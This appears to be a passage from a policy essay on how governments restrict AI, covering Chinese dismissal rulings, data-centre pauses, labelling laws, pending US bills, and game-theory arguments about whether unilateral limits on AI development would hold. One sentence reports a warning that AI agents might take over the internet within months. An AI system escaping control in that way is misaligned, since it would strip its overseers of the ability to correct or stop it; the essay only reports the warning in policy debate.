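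China has gone furthest in restricting dismissals, through its courts and arbitration panels. Chinese law lets an employer end a contract with notice if a major change in objective circumstances makes the contract impossible to perform. In a case that Beijing officials published in December 2025, a company argued that replacing manual map-data collection with AI was such a change. The panel disagreed, reasoning that the company had chosen to adopt the technology and should bear the risk. A Hangzhou court reached a similar conclusion in a case made public in April 2026. The employer had offered a quality-control worker another post at 15,000 yuan a month instead of 25,000, and dismissed him when he refused.

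These rulings make dismissal more expensive but do not stop companies from using AI. An employer can still retrain staff, offer them a comparable post or negotiate a payment, and it owes nothing to people it never hires. The rulings also do not set binding precedents as an American or British ruling might, although officials publicise such cases as guidance.

In June 2026, an editorial in China's official union newspaper called for further labour protections, urging the authorities not to leave automation "aimed solely at cutting jobs" to the market (Stanciuc 2026, *China's Workers' Daily calls for AI labour protections*). Citigroup had estimated that AI could displace 70 million Chinese workers. The editorial suggests that some officials are worried about unemployment, though an editorial in a state newspaper is not independent public pressure. Meanwhile, the government is promoting AI throughout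 the economy.

Unions elsewhere have also sought a veto over new technology. Hyundai's South Korean union said in January 2026 that it would not accept a single humanoid robot on the production line without an agreement. In the United States, National Nurses United wants union approval for any technology that affects patient care. American journalists won an arbitration case that made Politico's owner shut down two AI tools in May 2026, as Garekar reports. The union won on quality as much as on jobs, because the tools had published error-filled reports without editorial review.

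None of the governments in the table taxes companies for replacing workers with AI. Senator Elizabeth Warren has proposed higher taxes on corporations, capital gains and AI infrastructure, which would raise money from the industry without requiring proof that a machine took a particular job. The difficulty of proving this has long been a problem for proposals to tax companies that replace workers with machines. South Korea's so-called robot tax of 2017 only reduced a tax break for investment in automation, and the European Parliament rejected a robot tax the same year.

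General limits on AI at work have done worse than rules for single professions. In October 2025 Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoed a bill that would have barred employers from relying on software alone to discipline or dismiss staff. Business groups had opposed the bill, which would have benefited workers in every industry.

### Governments that loosened their rules

While American towns tightened their rules, the EU delayed some of its own. The AI Omnibus, in force since July 2026, postpones the AI Act's main duties for high-risk systems from August 2026 to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The postponed duties include those on software that selects, monitors or dismisses workers, so European employers got more time to comply just as evidence of AI's effect on hiring was growing. The Omnibus delayed the rules that cost industry most, but it also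 added a ban on AI tools that make sexual images of people without their consent, which hardly any legitimate firm would oppose.

The retreat from strict AI regulation began earlier. Kraus notes that the European Commission withdrew a proposed law on AI liability in early 2025, and that Japan passed a law to promote the technology. Some commentators called South Korea's law far friendlier to innovation than the EU's. Kraus attributes the shift partly to pressure from the Trump administration and partly to competition, lobbying and AI's growing commercial success. Chatham House found that other countries had not followed the EU's AI Act, contrary to what the Brussels effect would predict. Many had turned away from strict regulation or sought closer relations with Washington or Beijing.

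In the United States, the Senate voted 99–1 in July 2025 to remove a ban on state AI laws from a budget bill, but in December President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge such laws in court. His order also called for a federal law to override many of them. That law would spare state rules on children's safety and data-centre infrastructure, which include the kind of restriction that has since spread fastest.

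Federal safety measures remain voluntary. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). The agreement implements the accord that companies signed with the White House in September.

Three proposals in Congress would go further, but none had become law by 4 December 2026, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

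| Proposal | Main difference from the others |
|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Sets no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Requires approval before a company releases an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Places government evaluators inside companies and allows limits on how fast capabilities grow |

The SAFE AI Act would come closest to a true restriction on AI development, but most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months. All three proposals address dangerous models, and their main provisions would not stop an employer from replacing staff with a safe model.

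### Are states growing alike?

Governments are converging mainly on requiring labels for AI-generated content. The next table covers the United States, the EU, China, India, South Korea, Japan and Britain. It counts only national or EU rules and scores them yes or no, as for GM crops.

| Rule | Start of 2025 | December 2026 | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cap on the capabilities or training of AI models | 0 of 7 | 0 of 7 | 0 to 0 |
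| National halt to new data centres | 0 of 7 | 0 of 7 | 0 to 0 |
| Labels on AI-generated content | 1 of 7 | 4 of 7 | 0.35 to 0.49 |
| AI-specific protection against dismissal | 0 of 7 | 1 of 7 | 0 to 0.35 |

The fourth row counts China's rulings as a rule, which is a generous reading. The seven governments agree completely only on leaving development and national construction unrestricted. Policy on labels became stricter on average, but the governments are now almost evenly divided on it. The number of American states with a statewide pause on data-centre permits rose from none to two out of 50, which raised the standard deviation from 0 to 0.20.

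The American pauses, the Chinese rulings and the labelling laws in Asia meet the first of the four tests, because no treaty or supranational law required them. Within the EU, common rules on labels and banned uses are harmonization rather than parallel national restrictions.

Domestic pressure clearly came before most American limits on data centres, but it is harder to identify as a cause of the labelling rules. China, South Korea, India and the EU began to apply these rules within about a year of one another, but all were responding to realistic fakes that had become cheap to make. Regulators also knew of one another's work, so it is difficult to tell shared concern from copying. In China, the union newspaper's appeal came after the first published decisions on dismissals, so it cannot have caused them.

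American communities probably copied one another to some extent. Four Ohio towns banned data centres above 25 megawatts, and a proposed statewide measure used the same limit, according to MultiState's *AI Infrastructure Faces Growing Threats from Ballot Measures*. The most likely reason is a shared campaign, since one group, Conserve Ohio, supported charter amendments in ten cities and villages. Boise acted without having received any application, which also suggests that it was learning from trouble elsewhere. There is little sign that American towns copied Ireland or the Netherlands, so the similar restrictions in different countries seem to be independent responses to the same kind of building.

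Public backlash only partly explains which places have restricted data centres. India had no national movement against them and subsidised them, as the backlash explanation would predict. But public anger often fails to produce restrictions above the level of a town, and many American states with strong local opposition still have no statewide limit. Physical scarcity can also lead to restrictions without mass protest, as it did in Singapore, which was short of power.

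Job losses explain very little of this record. Only three of the 14 measures in the first table of restrictions directly concern jobs: New York's layoff notices, the Illinois therapy law and the Hangzhou ruling. The layoff notices don't restrict anything. The other two extend existing protections, a professional licence in Illinois and a labour contract in Hangzhou. Young people whom employers never hire have neither, although the evidence of displacement is strongest for them.

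## Whether national limits on AI would hold while other states continue

A country acting alone can slow job losses to AI in work that must be done locally, such as driving a lorry or nursing a patient.

Slowing the most capable AI would require every pivotal state to restrict development. The United States is certainly one, and China probably is too. *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (Castillo and Chan, 2026) reports that Chinese models are by some measures as capable as American ones.

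A country can protect jobs from AI without stopping the development of stronger models, and vice versa. If the United States and China both banned driverless lorries, drivers would keep their jobs while AI companies went on training stronger models. If both countries instead stopped the training of new models, employers could still use existing models to replace staff.

### The argument that separate limits can work

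Some critics of a long ban on AI say that only a global police state could enforce it, because research would move to wherever the rules were loosest. *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia*, a 2023 essay, replies that research rarely moves that way. Most innovation in an industry happens in one or a few cities, and few countries have the capital, educated workers and reliable laws to build a new centre. During the Covid-19 pandemic, for example, Russia and China approved vaccines before Western countries, but their vaccines worked less well because the best medical research was still in the West.

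According to the essay, only one or a few companies can do the most advanced work at several stages of the AI supply chain. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced chips. TSMC in Taiwan manufactures most of those chips, and the American company Nvidia designs most of the ones used to train AI. A few governments could therefore limit AI development worldwide, at least until other countries built their own suppliers.

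The argument about research centres is weaker for AI than for vaccines. China already has leading AI companies, so nobody would need to move there for development to continue. A halt in the United States alone could still slow progress. Suppose American companies stop improving their models and their nearest rivals are six months behind. If the rivals keep up their pace, they catch up after six months, and two years after the halt the world's best models are six months behind where they would have been without it. If the rivals advance at half speed because they have no new American work to learn from, they take a year to catch up, and after two years the best models are 18 months behind.

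The size of the delay therefore depends on how much the rivals were copying. In September 2026 three American security agencies accused Chinese developers of "aggressive, malicious" efforts to extract capabilities from models such as Claude and GPT. The method, called distillation, trains one model on another's answers. China's Commerce Ministry called the accusation groundless and said that many AI companies use distillation. If the agencies are right, Chinese progress would probably slow without new American models to copy. But a halt might also help China, since American researchers would be looking for work and chipmakers would be looking for customers.

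### Testing the nuclear precedent

*Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* uses nuclear power as its main evidence that one country's rules can slow a technology everywhere. In 1973, American officials expected nuclear power to provide 55.8% of the country's electricity by 2000, but its share has been about 20% since the late 1980s. The essay attributes the shortfall to safety rules that became stricter until new plants were uneconomical. It says these rules also seem to have held back reactor research in other countries, which still build designs from before 1970. China's experimental molten-salt reactor, for instance, follows an American one that ran from 1965 to 1969.

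Old designs are weak evidence for this claim. Utilities prefer proven reactors, and cheap fossil fuels gave every country less reason to develop new ones. China has a reactor based on a German design from the 1960s, so American research was not the only research that other countries might have continued. Regulation also does not explain why American reactor orders collapsed before the Three Mile Island accident.

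Nuclear power better supports the essay's narrower point that regulation can prevent innovation more easily than it can prevent copying. While Western construction stalled, China built dozens of reactors, mostly by improving on known types. Similarly, limits on AI development might delay systems that nobody has built yet but would do little about those already in use. The delay could matter a great deal to people worried about future systems, but much less to a claims clerk whose work an existing model can do.

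### Have advocates of restraint chosen convenient examples?

States have abandoned many other technologies. Governments began or considered 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes, and most ended without a bomb. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union each gave up radiological weapons, which would have spread radioactive dust, even though an attempt to ban them by treaty had failed. Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, adds that American regulators banned human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the infection killed about 500,000 people a year worldwide.

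Lists like these can mislead because they leave out failures. One reader of the 2023 essay pointed to alcohol prohibition, illegal drugs, online piracy and China's lost monopoly on silk, and suggested that bans fail when people can break them secretly and cheaply. Restrictions on the ribbon loom also belong among the failures, since Basel's industry began with a smuggled machine. Some apparent successes are doubtful as well. The Soviet Union signed a treaty against biological weapons and went on developing them, and cost helped to end plans for nuclear-powered aircraft.

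There is also a bias in the other direction. Historians may be missing many cases of restraint, because a weapon somebody built is easier to remember than one a committee rejected.

Training a leading AI model resembles building a reactor, because it takes scarce equipment, a lot of money and a site that is hard to hide. Running a copy of a finished model is more like sharing music files. On this evidence, limits on development should be easier to enforce than limits on private use. Limits on employers fall somewhere in between, because an insurer, for example, can hide its software but can't easily hide that it has no claims department.

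States have also found it easier to abandon a technology when it took years to bring in any revenue and one institution controlled it. AI products already bring in revenue, and several companies compete to sell them.

### Is AI development an arms race?

Many opponents of national limits assume that AI development is an arms race, in which a state that slows down loses to one that does not. Grace questions this with simple games. In the first, two players decide whether to build a weapon. A player who builds loses 1 unit, and a player who builds alone also takes 10 units from the other. Each player does better by building, whatever the other does.

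Grace then supposes that if anyone builds, there is some chance of a disaster that costs both players 10 units. Call that chance $q$. If the other player abstains, abstaining is worth 0 and building is worth

$$-1 + 10(1-q) - 10q = 9 - 20q$$

so a player should build only if $q$ is below 0.45. If the other player builds, abstaining is worth $-10$ and building is worth $-1-10q$, so a player should build if $q$ is below 0.9.

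| Chance of disaster | Best choice if the other abstains | Best choice if the other builds |
|---|---|---|
| Below 45% | Build | Build |
| 45% to 90% | Abstain | Build |
| Above 90% | Abstain | Abstain |

Grace made up the payoffs, so the exact percentages mean nothing. But in the middle row, two states could both hold back without a treaty if each expected the other to. Grace suggests that similar local rules could arise in different places and have the same effect as an international agreement, as happened with human cloning.

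Fear of unemployment does not change the game in this way. A government that fears a disaster has a reason not to build the technology at all, but one that fears job losses can build it, use it in its armed forces and sell it abroad while restricting its use by employers at home. Grace's argument therefore gives little reason to think that a backlash over jobs would slow development.

### Would the value of automation overwhelm the limits?

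In *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (2023), Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu considered it plausible that AI could speed up world economic growth about tenfold if it could do most human work. They argued that gains of that size would give states strong reasons not to block it. If two economies of equal size grew at 3% and 30% a year, the slower one would be about a tenth the size of the other after ten years. In the payoff model, $d$, the loss from restricting alone, would then be enormous, and few governments could keep such a restriction, however popular it was at first.

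Erdil and Besiroglu did not consider this outcome certain, and named strong regulation as one of the main things that could prevent it. Governments also act on the growth they expect, which may be much less than AI could deliver. In comments on the 2023 essay, its author doubted that many policymakers expected AI to raise growth above 20% within ten years, and noted that a British strategy document mentioned AI 15 times and "cyber" 45 times.

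That reply is less convincing now. President Trump said in September 2026 that "whoever wins AI, wins". Another reader of the essay pointed out that a nuclear plant takes six to eight years to build, while a company can train and sell an AI system within a year. Governments can therefore see what they would give up by restricting AI much sooner than they could with nuclear power.

### How restricted work could move abroad

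AI software can cross borders, and the best models with openly published weights trail the leading ones by only months. If a country stopped its own companies from offering a powerful model, anyone might be able to download a similar one from abroad within a year. Governments would still have some control, because running a model for thousands of employees takes expensive hardware, and a state can prosecute companies and people who leave to avoid its laws. The United States, for example, tried the cryptocurrency founder Sam Bankman-Fried in New York after he had moved his business to the Bahamas.

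Remote services are a bigger threat to protected jobs, because customers don't need to own or download any AI. If a country forbids its translation agencies to replace translators with AI, a publisher can send its manuscript to a foreign agency that has no such rule and get a cheaper translation back the next morning. The government could ban imported AI translations, but nobody may be able to tell whether the agency used AI.

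A licensing rule can prevent this if it requires a locally registered professional to sign off on the work, but programmers and customer-service staff do not need a licence.

Countries that export such services have the opposite problem. If an American bank replaces its Indian call centre with AI, the workers lose their jobs because of a decision made in the United States, and an Indian limit on AI cannot bring the contract back. India could forbid the call centre to use AI, but that might only encourage the bank to leave. Exporting countries may therefore see large job losses that no restriction of their own can prevent.

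### How Washington and Beijing reacted to a proposed slowdown

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for a global slowdown in AI development. He warned that AI agents might be able to take over the internet within six to twelve months unless researchers slowed down. *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) reports that the leaders of OpenAI and Google also supported a coordinated slowdown for safety.

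Trump rejected the idea the next day. He accepted that AI needed some regulation but worried about losing the American lead over China (ABC7 San Francisco, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*, 2026). On 14 September he wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART" president, and blamed efforts to limit AI on a conspiracy (Associated Press, *Trump dismisses new AI guardrails, says there is a ‘SICK conspiracy’*, 2026). Garekar thought Congress was too divided to pass major AI safety laws before a serious incident.

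Chinese officials were hostile too, but they were responding to a separate proposal from Amodei that Washington keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China and stop Chinese companies from using foreign data centres remotely. China's Commerce Ministry said this proved that the United States was pursuing "technological hegemony in AI", according to *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026). The state-run newspaper *Global Times* called the proposal an attempt at containment.

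Beijing might therefore accept a slowdown that did not preserve an American lead. Xi Jinping has said that AI must develop under human control, according to *China, US to open AI 'comm channel'* (2026), and China's minister of state security has called for a faster effort to manage AI's risks, but neither statement committed China to slowing down. Lizzi Lee, an analyst at the Asia Society, asked what cooperation on safety could look like while the United States denied China the most advanced computing power.

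Both governments softened their positions that autumn. Trump signed a voluntary safety accord with AI companies two weeks after dismissing guardrails, and in November he and Xi agreed on "minimum guardrails". *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that their disputes over AI chips and export controls remained. The United States and China each still fit the version of the payoff model in which a state considers only one rival's actions, so restrictions in Europe or Japan would hardly affect either country's decision.

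### Could unemployment push both countries towards the same limits?

The Chinese government has its own reasons to fear mass unemployment, including unrest. The New York Times' *AI大国を目指す中国が｢AIリストラ｣を許さない理由…裁判所の判決から見えた政府の意思* (2026) treats Chinese court rulings against AI-related dismissals as a sign of what the government wants. But workers remain vulnerable because China's leaders are promoting AI while growth is slow, according to Pak's *China's courts side with workers displaced by AI, but job anxiety persists* (2026).

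Under the rulings, dismissing a worker costs the employer fairly little. 许 (2026) reports in *公司以“AI替岗”为由裁员 劳动者被判获双倍赔偿* that one worker whose employer gave AI as the reason won double compensation. Ordinary severance in China is one month's pay for each year of service, so after five years the double rate comes to ten months' pay. If AI did the job for a tenth of the salary, the employer would recover that cost in about 11 months. Workers can ask for their jobs back instead, which could cost the employer more.

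American law protects most employees from dismissal much less than Chinese law does, so the same fear of job losses would probably lead to different measures in the United States, such as union contracts or state laws. The two countries are more likely to adopt matching limits to protect drivers' jobs. In 2024 a taxi company in the Chinese city of Wuhan asked the authorities to restrict driverless taxis, and in 2025 city councillors in Boston proposed requiring a human safety operator in them. Neither country has adopted a national ban on driverless taxis, but either could adopt one without losing taxi rides to the other.

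Unemployment could therefore lead both countries to limit the use of AI in local services and make dismissals more expensive. It is much less likely to stop them from developing more capable models. Leaders who think AI will decide which country is stronger can protect drivers and fund more AI research at the same time. They may argue that they need the revenue from AI to support people who lose their jobs.

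### Which limits would last

The payoff model gives different answers for the three types of restriction.

| | Development | Deployment | Infrastructure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political gain, $b$ | Small if voters mainly fear for jobs, larger if they fear a disaster | Large in the trades affected | Large near proposed sites |
| Loss from acting alone, $d$ | Very large for the United States and China, close to zero for most states | Small for local work, large for services that others can export | Small for a town, large for a country with leading AI companies |
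| Form of leakage | Researchers, investment and chips go to rivals | Customers buy from abroad | Companies build elsewhere |
| Would it last if others continued? | Probably not in a pivotal state | Yes for local or licensed work, doubtful for the rest | Often, but with little effect on the total built |

Cheap foreign competition led Prussia and Saxony to drop their bans on ribbon looms, and it could lead governments to drop limits on deploying AI in tradable services. The loom bans lasted for decades, partly because merchants had to carry ribbons across borders past guilds and customs officers. AI services face fewer obstacles, so within a few years governments might have to choose between repealing a limit and protecting it from imports.

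Data-centre restrictions are the only result of the backlash so far that could slow AI development in a pivotal state. A company that loses one site can usually find another, but this gets harder as more places refuse. If enough American towns and states refused, computing power would become more expensive for every developer, even if no town had meant to slow AI. By October 2026, such restrictions had delayed very little construction. Companies could also build abroad, although the US government might not want the country's most advanced AI systems to be located elsewhere.

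### What other states can do

Most countries have no leading AI company, so they could ban the training of very powerful models and give up almost nothing, just as many did when they banned human cloning. Because these bans would stop nobody from training such a model, even fifty of them would leave AI development almost unchanged, though they would look like a wave of restrictions.

The countries that supply the chip industry have more influence. If the Netherlands stopped exporting ASML's machines, or Taiwan stopped making advanced chips for AI companies, development would slow in both the United States and China. But voters who fear for their jobs are unlikely to ask for either measure, because ASML is the most valuable company in the Netherlands, and Taiwan depends on chips for its income and on the United States for its security. The Dutch government does restrict sales to China, but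 it extended those controls after American pressure, so they are closer to a policy imposed from abroad than to a response to public anger.

Large markets also have some influence. If the European Union barred the sale of models whose training exceeded a limit, a company that earned much of its revenue there might comply, but it could instead leave the market or sell Europeans an older model.

### Would separate laws make a treaty easier?

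National limits can make a later agreement easier to reach. A country that has already restricted something gives up less by promising to continue, and its companies have a reason to want their foreign rivals under the same rules. European governments agreed on common limits for sulphur dioxide after several had set their own. If the situation resembles the middle row of Grace's game, other states may also conclude from each new law that they can safely hold back.

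But a state that restricts first has less to bargain with. If the United States limited development on its own, China would already have what it wanted from an agreement and might offer nothing in return. Governments may also lose interest in a treaty once they have laws that satisfy their voters, which may help explain why attempts at a binding ban on reproductive cloning failed. Their laws may also define the same thing differently, and changing them to match could reopen old arguments at home.

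A country could avoid restricting AI first by passing a conditional law that takes effect only when named rivals adopt similar restrictions. The European Union tried something like this with climate policy. It committed to cutting emissions by 20% by 2020 and offered to cut them by 30% if other rich countries made comparable promises. Those countries did not do enough to satisfy the EU, so the target stayed at 20%. A conditional law does not guarantee that rivals will adopt restrictions.

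Such a law also requires each side to check what the other is doing. The United States and China have agreed on a channel for AI incidents, as Wu (2026) reports in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, but it only lets them communicate and does not provide for inspections. Laws that protect jobs would do little to fill that gap, because inspectors who check why a company dismissed its staff learn nothing about how much computing power a foreign laboratory is using to train its next model.
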